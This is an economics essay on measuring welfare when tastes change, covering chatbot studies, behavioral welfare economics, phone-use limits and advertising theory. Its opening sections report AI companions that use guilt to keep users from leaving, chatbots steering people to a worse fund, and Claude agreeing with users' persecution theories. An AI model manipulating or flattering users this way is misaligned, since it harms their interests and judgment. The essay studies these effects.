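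These results compare one kind of chatbot with another, so they do not show that chatbots in general have no benefits. De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, and a six-week study in which college students with a wellness-oriented companion had better well-being than students without one. De Freitas also describes an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One character told the user that it existed only for them. Such tactics made people stay longer, but extra time spent out of guilt is poor evidence that users enjoy the service more or have developed a preference for it.

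The trial also shows a problem with training chatbots on ratings of brief interactions, as developers commonly do. In the first session, relationship-seeking had an 11-point advantage, nearly three times its level a month later. First impressions overstated the appeal of the warmer versions and understated how much people would come to like the colder ones. Ratings of helpfulness were more stable and showed no clear advantage for the warmer versions.

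Later ratings would avoid some of these mistakes, but they are not necessarily the right standard. A participant in her twentieth session knows the chatbot better than she did in her first, which is a reason to trust her later opinion. But a month of conversations may also have changed what she wants from it.

### Advice that changes spending

Even a short conversation with an AI assistant can change what people do without changing their tastes. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) recruited about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group received information about past inflation. Another talked to the assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third group did both, and the fourth did neither.

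This design separates people's expectations from what they do about them. In a simple form, the relationship is:

planned spending = a + c × expected inflation

The information about inflation creates random variation in expectations, so researchers can estimate c, the effect of expectations on spending. They can then compare c with and without the conversation to see whether AI changed that effect. In practice, households respond much less to higher expected inflation than they do in many economic models, where they respond strongly, for example by buying a car before its price rises.

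Gorodnichenko and Heil found that AI advice changed how expectations affected planned and actual spending. Respondents mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back. The conversation left their uncertainty, explanations of inflation and understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. The researchers concluded that people may know what will happen to prices without knowing how to respond.

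This is evidence of the effect of advice, which may have changed a respondent's belief about which action would serve her best even if her beliefs about inflation stayed the same. Five minutes of budgeting suggestions are much less likely to have made her care less about holidays or restaurant meals. The effect on her welfare therefore depends on whether the advice suited her circumstances. Cutting back may help a household with expensive debts, while a household that will soon need a new car might do better to buy it early.

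Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked participants to choose between two virtual index funds. One fund strictly dominated the other, which makes this a clearer test of how far advice can move choices, because the dominated fund was worse for everyone. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants were told that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive had a smaller effect.

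If investors care only about their returns, differences in taste cannot justify choosing the worse fund. The chatbot must have misled them or discouraged them from checking for themselves. It still had a very large influence on their choices, so changes in what people buy after talking to a chatbot are weak evidence that their tastes have changed. The clothing experiment by Zac and Gal, in which people who used chatbots spent more, is weak evidence for the same reason.

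### Value judgments in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for changes in people's beliefs, values and actions in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from a week in December 2025. Language models rated each relevant conversation on a four-level scale for its potential to distort the user's view of reality, value judgments or actions. On a test set, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's.

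Value judgment distortion is the closest of these to a change in taste. It can occur when users ask the chatbot to settle moral questions, such as whether they were wrong in an argument or whether a partner is abusive, and treat its answer as authoritative. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as regret or actions based on false beliefs. The rates of severe potential for distortion of values and actions come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

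| What might be distorted | Severe potential | Signs that distortion had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Users generally asked for Claude's verdicts and seldom challenged them. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether Claude made people more deferential or whether deferential people asked it for verdicts more often.

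The researchers mostly observed Claude giving advice and reinforcing beliefs that users already held. In some cases, Claude agreed with elaborate theories about surveillance or persecution. In others, users sent messages that Claude had written for them and then regretted it; one typical complaint was "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues found no distorted value judgments in 1.5 million conversations, but they could detect such cases only when users recognized the harm within the same conversation. If the method could have detected every case, the true rate would very probably be below 1 in 500,000 (statisticians get this limit by dividing three by the number of observations). The researchers found some cases in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users rated those conversations below average, but they rated conversations with only the potential for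 distortion above average.

Regret is a particularly poor test of whether someone's values have changed. A woman who has adopted a chatbot's view of what matters in a marriage will judge her decisions by that view, and may be glad she asked. She would express regret only if her old values survived or later returned. Beliefs are easier to check, because a conspiracy theory can be false even if the person who holds it never doubts it. To detect a lasting change in values, researchers would need to ask people what they care about before they start using a chatbot, and again long afterward.

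## Measuring welfare when choices are inconsistent

At night, a viewer may refuse $10 to switch off her feed, although she would have agreed to do it for $5 that morning. Her tastes need not have changed. Behavioral welfare economics tries to measure what things are worth to people whose choices vary with the setting. Some of its methods treat one set of choices as reflecting the person's real preferences. Bernheim and the economist Antonio Rangel developed a method that instead allows choices to conflict and gives a range of values.

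### Options and the conditions of choice

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe a decision by the set of options, X, and an ancillary condition, d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the setting that may affect what a person chooses but not what the options are worth to her. Examples are when she chooses, which option is the default, and a number she happens to see just beforehand. An economist records her choices as C(X, d), which can differ between conditions even when the options are the same.

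Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating options from ancillary conditions by imagining that someone else makes the decision. A planner picking a car for a woman can ask whether she would choose red or green, because the color means the same to her whoever picks it. The time at which she would have chosen is an ancillary condition because it doesn't matter to her once the planner is choosing. Hunger is not an ancillary condition, because it affects how much a person enjoys a meal even if someone else orders it.

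Autoplay is part of what the feed offers a viewer if she likes not having to pick the next video, but it is an ancillary condition if it only makes her less likely to stop.

Bernheim and Rangel then replace revealed preference with a stricter relation called unambiguous choice, written P*:

x P* y if, for every (X, d) in which X contains both x and y, y is not in C(X, d)

Option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If she chooses x in some settings and y in others, neither ranks above the other. For someone whose choices are consistent, this ranking is the same as ordinary revealed preference.

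A ranking that goes in a circle is useless for measuring welfare, and Bernheim and Rangel proved that ranking options by unambiguous choice never produces one. Suppose that, when choosing between two options at a time, a man picks a film over a series, a series over a feed, and a feed over a film. These choices form a circle. If he then picks the film when all three are available, he has chosen each of the film and the feed when the other was available. Those two are therefore unranked, which breaks the circle. Bernheim and Rangel also proved that any other ranking that never overrules a person's choices can rank only some of the pairs that unambiguous choice ranks.

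### From one surplus figure to a range

Suppose a researcher asks a viewer how much he would have to pay her to give up her feed for one evening. She would want $4 if he asked the day before, but $12 for the same evening if he asked when autoplay was already starting the next video.

| Payment offered | Choice the day before | Choice with autoplay on | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $4 | Keeps the feed | Keeps the feed | Feed above payment |
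| Between $4 and $12 | Takes the payment | Keeps the feed | None |
| More than $12 | Takes the payment | Takes the payment | Payment above feed |

The feed is therefore worth between $4 and $12 to her. A standard survey would produce one of these two figures, depending on when it reached her. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gives a similar example of a person who would accept various amounts between $3 and $5 for an object, and recommends living with the ambiguity.

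Unlike a statistical margin of error, this range would not narrow if more people were asked. It can still settle some decisions. If the viewer gave up the feed for the evening in exchange for $2 off her phone bill, she would lose by both standards. With $15 off, she would gain by both. With $8 off, the method gives no answer.

Misleading ratings can also create a range. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's models, the value a person puts on a good when she chooses is scaled by an arbitrary number. If an album is worth $10 to a listener without the ratings, and the ratings she sees multiply this by anything from 0.8 to 1.4, the range is $8 to $14. As the ratings' influence shrinks, the range narrows toward an ordinary surplus figure.

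Some ranges are too wide to be much use. In Sunstein's Facebook pilot, the median answer was $1 a month when people were asked what they would pay to use Facebook, and $59 when they were asked what they would accept to give it up. If one person gave both answers, and the questions differed only in whether they described Facebook as already hers, the method would put its value anywhere between $1 and $59 a month.

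### Discarding mistakes

An economist can narrow the range by leaving out choices that rest on a mistake. Many economists define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences. Bernheim points out that this is circular, because they also infer those preferences from the choices they do not consider mistaken.

He would instead look for misunderstandings. He distinguishes direct judgments, which concern the outcomes a person cares about for their own sake, from indirect judgments about how to get them. Only indirect judgments can be mistaken in his sense. His example is an American in Britain who looks left and steps into the road as a bus approaches from the right. The pedestrian wants to cross safely but is wrong about how to do it, so he would probably thank anyone who pulled him back.

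As Thoma (2021) explains in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Bernheim sets two conditions for calling a choice a mistake. First, the person must misunderstand the options or their outcomes in a way that conflicts with information she has. Second, she would have chosen differently without the misunderstanding. The second condition is needed because people sometimes make the right choice for the wrong reason.

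Suppose the viewer expects to watch for half an hour with autoplay on, but her phone's records show that she usually watches for three hours. After seeing the records, she would need only $7 to give up the evening's feed with autoplay on. The economist can then discard the $12 answer, which narrows the range to between $4 and $7.

Removing a mistake can also raise the bottom of the range. Suppose that on the day before, the viewer had forgotten that the feed would carry a live concert, and would have needed $6 after a reminder. The range would then be $6 to $7.

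If she knows exactly how long she will watch and how tired she will be, and still needs $12, the conflict is between what she wants in advance and what she wants in the moment, with no misunderstanding to correct. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would trust the advance choice because temptation affects it less, while others would trust the choice in the moment because people fully appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. A record of her choices cannot settle this disagreement, so Bernheim and Rangel would keep both choices.

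Economists who study self-control often measure welfare by the choices people make in advance, which gives one figure instead of a range. An experiment on phone use shows that the estimate can depend heavily on this decision.

### Limits and bonuses on phone use

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song set out to measure how much of people's social media use comes from habit and how much from poor self-control. They use "habit formation" to mean that using an app now increases demand for it later, and "self-control problem" to mean that people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance. Either can exist without the other. For example, someone may read the news every morning out of habit and be content with that.

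The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in spring 2020. Each participant installed an app that recorded every five seconds which program was on the phone's screen. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

To measure habit, Allcott and colleagues offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants used the six apps 56 minutes a day, or 39%, less than the control group. Without a habit, their use would have returned to its old level as soon as the payments ended, but they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that.

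To measure self-control, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes took effect only the next day, so participants had to decide in advance. Some could override a limit immediately, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and others could not override it at all. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, yet 89% set limits tight enough to restrict their usual use. Access to the tool reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

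People without self-control problems would have little reason to restrict themselves. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Participants also seem to have only partly foreseen how much they would use their phones. The control group repeatedly underestimated its future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the surveys had just reminded participants of their recent use.

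Participants were aware of their habits but did little in response. They correctly predicted that the bonus would keep reducing their use after it ended. Someone who took this into account would have begun cutting back before the bonus started, to make the later reduction easier. Participants learned about the bonus three weeks ahead, but they cut back in advance by only about 12% as much as the researchers' model implies for people who fully consider their habits.

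### The share of use due to self-control problems

Allcott and colleagues combined the two treatments in a model in which temptation makes an hour on the apps seem more valuable in the moment than it did in advance. The response to the bonus makes it possible to express the strength of that temptation in dollars. The bonus put a price of $2.50 on each hour of use and reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes for each dollar. The limit tool reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in its first three weeks, so the temptation it removed was equivalent to about $1.09 an hour.

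This calculation leaves out the effect of temptation on habit. A person who gives in today has a stronger habit next month, which leads to more use even if the temptation is no stronger. From the way the bonus's effects faded, the model's estimates imply that each minute of regular daily use adds about 0.49 of a minute through habit. The long-run effect of removing temptation is then:

24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

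That is 31% of the original 153 minutes. About half of this share is the direct effect of temptation, and the rest comes from habits that temptation builds. The figure leaves out other habits, since a person who keeps using a platform because she has learned to find better videos or has made friends there may be better off for it.

The 48-minute reduction was estimated rather than observed, and one result counts against it. If weaker habits add to the effect of the limits, the effect should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. This may be because participants lost some motivation, or because habits respond differently to limits than to payments. The researchers also assumed that the tool removed all temptation, but many participants overrode their limits, so the estimate is probably too low.

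Individuals differ widely from this average. In a 2026 policy brief, also titled *Digital addiction*, the same economists report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also warn that the experiment took place early in the pandemic and before short videos became so widespread. The surveys guided participants through setting limits, so simply adding such a tool to a phone would probably have less effect.

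### What the extra minutes cost

The price of temptation also gives a money value for overuse. Judged by what people wanted in advance, the first extra minute does almost no harm, while the last one costs them at a rate of $1.09 an hour. With a straight-line demand curve, the average is half of that:

(24.3 / 60) hours × $1.09 / 2 ≈ $0.22 a day

Over three weeks this comes to $4.62, close to the $4.20 that participants would give up to keep the limit tool. For 254 million American social media users, the 2026 brief estimates the loss at $20.3 billion a year. It also cites estimates that individual platforms generate between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, so a service can be very valuable to people who use it more than they would like.

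The $4.62 gain from removing these minutes over three weeks depends on judging welfare by people's advance choices. Judged by their choices in the moment, the minutes are worth having. Their value falls from $1.09 an hour for the first minute to zero for the last, so on the same demand curve they add up to a benefit of $0.22 a day, and removing them would be a loss of $4.62 over three weeks. If both kinds of choice count, Bernheim and Rangel's method does not rank having the minutes against not having them.

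The demand for limits cannot settle whether to favor advance choices, because it is an advance choice too. Participants' survey answers are better evidence. People with access to the limit tool said their actual phone use was closer to their ideal, were more likely to say their phones made their lives better, and reported losing less sleep to their phones. But the improvement in their overall well-being was too small to distinguish from zero. The case for favoring advance choices is therefore fairly good for people who regret their late nights, but weaker for the 42% of participants who said at the start that they used their phones the right amount.

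### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, raise a more basic objection to corrections of this kind. They use the term "preference purification" for treating inconsistent choices as errors and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those errors. In their view, this assumes that every person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, and that a faulty psychological shell prevents this agent from getting what it wants. Psychologists can explain how attention, hunger or fear of loss affects choices, but Infante and colleagues argue that nothing in those explanations requires such an agent.

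One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who already owned a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told that they own a mug seems a poor reason for students to value it twice as much, but the experiment does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than just after lunch. The time of choosing seems irrelevant to what someone should eat a week later, but the inconsistency does not show which choice is correct. An economist who calls it a mistake to choose a chocolate bar over an apple may be relying on her own opinion of what people should eat.

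Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly errors. When two energy companies sell the same electricity, a household that picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. There is no such ranking for an apple and a chocolate bar, or for evenings with and without a feed.

Bernheim agrees with much of this. He thinks true preferences are a fiction. In his view, people have many separate feelings and concerns, and weigh them only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. The weights can depend on the setting, so two conflicting choices may both be sound. His *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms, which Sugden had developed further in his book *The Community of Advantage*. According to Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Bernheim defends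 his method by saying it corrects only errors of fact or logic, and leaves alone people's judgments about what matters to them.

This answers the objection to reporting a range, and Sugden concedes that this part of the method needs no inner agent. He still objects to discarding choices as mistakes, and uses a study of compound interest that Bernheim helped to conduct to illustrate the problem. Suppose a woman values an investment at $120 today when told it will pay $197 in ten years, but at $105 when told that $100 will earn 7% a year for ten years, which is the same payoff. If she does not understand compound interest, the study's method treats $120 as the correct figure.

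Sugden replies that a final sum and a rate of return are equally good descriptions of the same investment. The woman may never have separated facts from values in the way the correction requires. Bernheim has the better argument if the woman was trying to work out the final sum and got it wrong. But if she was responding to how attractive each description sounded, it is hard to say which of her answers was mistaken.

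The same doubt applies to the viewer whose price fell from $12 to $7 when she saw her phone's records. She may have corrected a false belief about how long she would watch, or the records may have made wasted time seem more important to her than it had a minute earlier. A researcher could test this by showing the records to viewers who already know how long they watch. If their prices also fall, the records do more than correct a mistake.

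Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel by basing welfare on people's underlying desires instead of on a complete ranking of options. A café customer may want her snack to be tasty, healthy and cheap without having an exact rate for trading off one against another. If she takes whichever of chocolate or a banana is at eye level, her desires may not determine which is better for her, in which case leaving the two unranked describes her accurately. Sugden doubts that even these desires are stable, since what matters to people can depend on what has caught their attention. He would judge markets and policies by the opportunities they give people instead of trying to measure welfare.

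Sunstein (2020) argues in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that the distinction between direct and indirect judgments protects fewer choices from correction than it seems to. Even a preference for apples over pears may be an indirect judgment, because hardly anyone wants apples for their own sake. A viewer likewise wants a feed for relaxation, amusement or news, and could be wrong about whether it provides them. Most choices about digital services are then open to correction in principle. Which ones should be corrected depends a good deal on how strong the evidence of a mistake has to be, and Thoma would require strong evidence.

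### When no setting is neutral

Comparing settings can help distinguish a better feed from a more addictive one. In a 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if users would rather not have it when they choose in advance, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. Both kinds of feature increase use. In the $4 to $12 example, a more entertaining feed might raise both figures, to $6 and $14, while a more addictive one might raise only the upper figure.

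But a feed that changes the viewer's tastes can also raise both figures. Suppose that after a year she would need $15 to give up the feed if she chose the day before, and $20 if she chose with autoplay on. The gap between the settings has narrowed, so she looks more consistent, and the feed looks more valuable. Neither setting shows what the feed would be worth to her if she had never used it, because it has already changed her tastes in both.

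The researchers recruited participants for the phone experiment through Facebook and Instagram, so the participants were already users. The limit tool showed how their plans differed from their behavior, but the plans themselves may have reflected years of use. Paying people to stay away for a month, as in the earlier Facebook experiment, gives them more distance from that use, but it still does not show what someone who had never joined would choose.

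An economist could try to treat a year of exposure as another ancillary condition and combine the old and new answers into a range of $4 to $20. This requires a record of what people chose before they used the service, which few studies have. It also conflicts with Bernheim and Rangel's test. The viewer's acquired taste, like hunger and unlike the time of choosing, would affect how much she enjoyed her evening even if someone else decided how she spent it.

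Bernheim is wary of claims about distortions that are present in every setting. If a man never orders salad, an economist might propose that he prefers it but always acts from habit. Bernheim would reject this unless the man chose salad in some setting. His rule stops economists from inventing hidden preferences to suit themselves. It also means that an influence strong enough to affect every choice will count as a preference, even though a weaker one that affects only some choices, such as those made late at night, may count as a distortion.

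Sunstein gives the example of a keen meat-eater who comes to love salad and despise meat, partly because he has learned something and partly because his preferences have changed. Comparing his choices at lunch and at dinner cannot show how much of the shift came from learning and how much from changed preferences.

Allcott and colleagues faced a related problem. In their model, past phone use can make further use more attractive, which shows up in people's choices. It can also make people better or worse off regardless of how much they use their phones now, for example by strengthening their friendships or reducing their peace of mind. A person cannot undo her past use, so if she ignores the future, this second effect has no influence on what she chooses today. Two users could therefore make identical choices in every setting even if years on the same apps had been good for one and bad for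 the other. The researchers could not estimate this effect, so they did not attempt a full welfare analysis.

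## Judging a change by the old and the new preferences

A woman uses a free online service every month. At first, the h-th hour is worth 10 − h dollars to her, after subtracting the value of what she would otherwise do with it. She stops at 10 hours, when another hour would be worth nothing. A year later, the h-th hour is worth 20 − h dollars and she stops at 20 hours. Suppose the service is the same and she has learned nothing new about it, so only her tastes have changed.

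A researcher who measured her consumer surplus in both years would add up the value of the hours she used each time:

before: ∫₀¹⁰ (10 − h) dh = 100 − 50 = $50

after: ∫₀²⁰ (20 − h) dh = 400 − 200 = $200

The measured gain is $150. Yet all that has changed in her life is that she spends ten more hours a month on the service, and those hours are worth much less than $150 by either set of tastes:

extra hours by the new tastes: ∫₁₀²⁰ (20 − h) dh = 200 − 150 = +$50

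extra hours by the old tastes: ∫₁₀²⁰ (10 − h) dh = 0 − 50 = −$50

| | Value of 10 hours | Value of 20 hours | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tastes | $50 | $0 | −$50 |
| New tastes | $150 | $200 | +$50 |

Subtracting the top left figure from the bottom right one gives $150, but this mixes the old tastes with the new. The $150 includes $100 for the first ten hours, which she was already using and now values more highly. Dollars under the two sets of tastes may not be comparable.

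Mixing standards distorts the measurement of small changes even more. If the value of each hour had risen by $1 instead of $10, she would have used 11 hours. The extra hour would be worth 50 cents by her new tastes and −50 cents by her old ones, but measured surplus would rise by $10.50. A recommender designed to raise measured surplus could therefore do so by changing people's tastes, even if it hardly changed what they did.

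### A monopolist who advertises

Economists first worked through this problem for advertising. According to Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, the economist Braithwaite judged advertising in 1928 by the tastes people had before they saw it. Dixit and Norman (1976), in *Advertising and Welfare*, published in a journal in 1978, also counted the advertiser's profit and asked what would follow from using the new tastes instead. They required the analyst to judge the market before and after the advertising by the same tastes, but did not say which tastes were right.

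In the simplest version of their market, a monopolist makes a product at a constant cost per unit. Advertising increases demand, and the monopolist responds by selling more at a higher price. Suppose a company makes shampoo for $2 a bottle and can sell Q thousand bottles at a price of 10 − Q dollars. It makes the most profit by selling 4,000 bottles at $6. An advertising campaign then raises what people will pay by $2 a bottle, and the company now makes the most profit, before the cost of the campaign, by selling 5,000 bottles at $7. All figures in the table are in thousands of dollars.

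| Effect of the campaign | By old tastes | By new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price on the first 4,000 bottles | −4 | −4 |
| Value of the next 1,000 bottles, minus their price | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Profit before paying for the campaign | +9 | +9 |
| Total before paying for the campaign | +3.5 | +5.5 |

The company will run the campaign if it costs less than $9,000. If it costs $7,000, the company gains $2,000, but total welfare falls by $3,500 measured by the old tastes and by $1,500 measured by the new ones. The company has a reason to advertise because $4,000 of its extra profit comes from charging more for bottles that people would have bought anyway. That $4,000 is a transfer from buyers to the company, so it adds nothing to total welfare.

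For a small increase in advertising, Bagwell summarizes the result as:

change in welfare ≈ change in profit − (quantity already sold × rise in price)

This holds by both sets of tastes, because they value only the extra units differently, and a small increase in advertising sells few extra units. A monopolist keeps advertising until a little more would add nothing to profit. The first term is then zero, so the last bit of advertising lowers welfare by the second term. Dixit and Norman found that the case against advertising was even stronger in markets with several firms.

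A free service cannot raise its price, but it can show more advertisements. Suppose the woman's service responds to her new tastes by adding advertisements that reduce the value of each hour to her by $4. She would use it for 16 hours. By her new tastes, those hours are worth $128, $22 less than the ten hours without advertisements that she had before. By her old tastes, she is $82 worse off. The researcher who compares surplus across the two years would still report a gain of $128 − $50 = $78.

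### Objections to Dixit and Norman

The result depends on advertising raising the price. *Advertising and Welfare* (Tremblay and Tremblay, 2012) describes evidence on both sides. In a study of eyeglasses in the United States, the average price was $37.48 in states that restricted advertising and $17.98 in states that allowed it. But national food brands cost on average 40% more than store brands, and studies of beer and cigarettes found that a little more advertising raised prices. Where advertising lowers the price, the formula above implies that a monopolist advertises too little.

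In a comment also called *Advertising and Welfare*, Fisher and McGowan (1979) objected that Dixit and Norman had ignored the value of the advertising itself. If a glamorous campaign makes washing one's hair feel more luxurious, the people who already bought the shampoo benefit too. In the example, they would gain $2 on each of 4,000 bottles, or $8,000. Adding this to the total measured by the new tastes gives $13,500, so a campaign costing $7,000 is well worth running. By this measure, the company has too little reason to advertise, since it would pay at most $9,000 for the campaign.

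The disputed $8,000 corresponds to the $100 in the first example. Dixit and Norman replied that the real question was whether people care about advertising in itself or whether it only shifts their preferences among goods. *Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Alston, Chalfant and Piggott, 1997) recounts that Dixit and Norman suspected some people would choose the first view because they disliked the consequences of the second. That may be true of some economists, but it is not an argument against the first view, and some buyers do pay for prestige.

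Shapiro (1980), in another comment with the same title, pointed out that Dixit and Norman's method can miss a gain when there is more than one buyer. Suppose a vase costs $5 to make. Ann would pay $8 for one and Ben would pay $5, so the maker charges $8 and sells one to Ann. Advertising then raises what Ben would pay to $12, and the maker charges $12 and sells one to Ben instead. This switch is a gain of $4 by the new tastes ($12 for Ben against $8 for Ann) but a loss of $3 by the old ones ($5 against $8). The method misses the $4 gain because it assumes that the vase was already going to whoever valued it most by the new tastes.

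Schmalensee (1982), in *Advertising and Market Structure*, considered advertising that does not change the price. Whether a monopolist advertises too much or too little then depends on whether the last unit sold is worth its price by people's "true" tastes. Anyone who treats the tastes people had before any advertising as the true ones will conclude that there is too much. Schmalensee called this reasoning circular, because one could just as easily treat the tastes produced by unlimited advertising as the true ones and conclude that there is too little.

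At 20 hours of the free service, one more hour is worth about −$10 by the woman's original tastes and nothing by her present ones. If another year would make the h-th hour worth 30 − h dollars, the extra hour is worth about $10 by the tastes she would have then. More influence over her would therefore look harmful, harmless or beneficial, depending on which year's tastes are the standard. Dixit and Norman avoid the objection only where a higher price, or something that works like one, makes the change harmful by every standard in dispute.

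### Fixed tastes and advertising as a good

The opposing view avoids the choice between old and new tastes by denying that tastes change. Stigler and Becker, who explained a growing love of music as a growth in skill, gave a similar account of advertising. They were answering John Kenneth Galbraith, who had argued that the central function of advertising is to create desires. In their model, people want things such as prestige, and they produce it from goods like jewelry. Advertising raises the amount of prestige that each piece provides:

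price of a unit of prestige = price of the jewelry / units of prestige it provides

If a $100 necklace provides 5 units of prestige, each unit costs $20. If advertising raises this to 8 units, each costs $12.50. The buyer's demand for prestige has not changed, but prestige has become cheaper, so she buys more of it and may buy more jewelry.

Stigler and Becker wrote that advertising leads a household to believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more from the product. Whether the belief is correct made no difference to their purpose of explaining what people buy, but it matters a lot for welfare. If a necklace bought for prestige impresses nobody, the price of prestige has not really fallen, and the buyer has a false belief that an economist should correct.

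*A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) treats advertisements as something people consume alongside the product. A person has one fixed set of preferences that covers both. The advertisements make the product worth more to her, whether she enjoys or dislikes them. Because her preferences don't change, economists can use their standard methods. In this model, a monopolist supplies too little advertising if people enjoy it and it does not raise the price, because the company cannot collect all of the benefit from its customers.

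Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, noticed that this theory leaves room for most of Galbraith's complaint. An advertisement can sell a phone by making it more enjoyable to own, or by making people unhappy without it. In an invented example:

| | With the phone | Without the phone | Most she would pay for the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advertisement | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| Flattering advertisement | $600 | $0 | $600 |
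| Advertisement that causes discontent | $500 | −$100 | $600 |

Both advertisements raise demand by the same amount, but only the flattering one makes anybody better off. The other makes people without the product feel worse, as green message bubbles embarrass people who do not own an iPhone. Quiggin proposed telling them apart by whether people would pay to see the advertisement or would have to be paid to see it. Since television companies have to offer programs to get people to watch commercials, he concluded that most advertising is bad for its audience.

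That conclusion does not necessarily follow. People may dislike commercials only because they interrupt the program. If a watch brings prestige, its owner benefits when other people see the advertisements, so she may value the campaign without wanting to watch it. The test works better for a feature that affects only its user, such as a personalized feed, if she knows how it will affect her.

### What fixed tastes imply for the free service

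If the woman's tastes are fixed, 20 hours on the service after a year of exposure is a different good from 20 hours without that exposure. The −$50 figure then values 20 hours of use with only a beginner's benefit from each hour, which she never had. If the exposure gave her a skill that makes each hour worth $10 more to her, and changed nothing else in her life, the right figure is $150, minus whatever it cost her to acquire the skill.

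But the value of an hour on the service is net of what else she could do with it, so it also rises by $10 if everything else becomes $10 an hour less enjoyable. Suppose she has 40 free hours a month. She moves ten of them to the service and loses $50, measured by the original value of her other activities. She still spends 20 hours on those activities, and each is now worth $10 less, so she loses another $200 and the exposure leaves her $250 worse off in total.

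The two cases produce the same hours of use and the same measured surplus, although the true effects are +$150 and −$250. So even when tastes are fixed and the question has a single right answer, the woman's use of the service does not reveal it. Alston and colleagues note that, within a household budget, when advertising raises demand for one good, demand for some other good has to fall, so studies of a single market can easily mislead. The same reasoning applies to time, because a day has a fixed number of hours.

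### Evidence that could separate the two views

Some evidence can show whether advertising works by informing people. Tremblay and Tremblay describe Ackerberg's study of Yoplait 150, a new low-calorie yogurt. Ackerberg reasoned that information should affect only people who had not yet bought the yogurt, while prestige or persuasion should affect everyone. The advertisements raised demand among new buyers but had no such effect on experienced ones, which suggests that they worked by informing people.

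A product's image is much harder to distinguish from a change in taste. Most drinkers could not tell one regular American beer from another in blind tests, but they generally preferred a beer with a label to the same beer without one. The label may be part of what they enjoy, as Becker and Murphy would say, or advertising may have changed their tastes in favor of the brand. Tremblay and Tremblay acknowledge that the results fit both explanations.

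Stigler and Becker's account of music is easier to test, because skill should affect more than listening time. A jazz listener who has gained skill should be better at recognizing a tune under an improvisation or telling two saxophonists apart. If her listening has doubled but she is no better at such tasks, a change in taste or habit becomes more likely. The test is less useful for a feed of short videos, because it is not obvious what skill a viewer would gain.

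A more general approach is to ask people the same question before and after the exposure. Researchers would describe two packages to the woman, one with a year of exposure and 20 hours of use a month, and one with no exposure and 10 hours. They would ask which she preferred, then ask again a year later. If her preferences are fixed and she understood the description, her answer should stay the same. If she rejects the exposure beforehand but prefers it afterward, her preferences have probably changed.

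This test's weakness is that it assumes she understood the description. She may have been unable to imagine how much she would enjoy the service, in which case she has corrected a belief rather than changed her preferences. Letting her try it first would help, but it would also begin the exposure that might change her preferences.

Purchase data cannot show how advertising affects the satisfaction people get from goods. Bagwell notes that the fixed-taste view's predictions often depend on assumptions about things nobody can observe, such as how a household turns jewelry into prestige. Alston and colleagues add that they could not use their own demand model to detect advertising that changed the satisfaction people got from all goods at once, because purchases would stay the same.

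### When both sets of preferences agree

An analyst who does not want to choose between a consumer's old and new tastes can use a cautious rule. A change is an improvement if it is better by both sets of preferences, and harmful if it is worse by both. Otherwise the rule leaves the change unranked. This is similar to how Bernheim and Rangel treat choices made in different settings.

The shampoo campaign raises total welfare by both standards if it costs less than $3,500, and lowers it by both if it costs more than $5,500. Between those figures, the rule is inconclusive. The buyers alone are worse off by both standards, losing $5,500 by their old tastes and $3,500 by their new ones.

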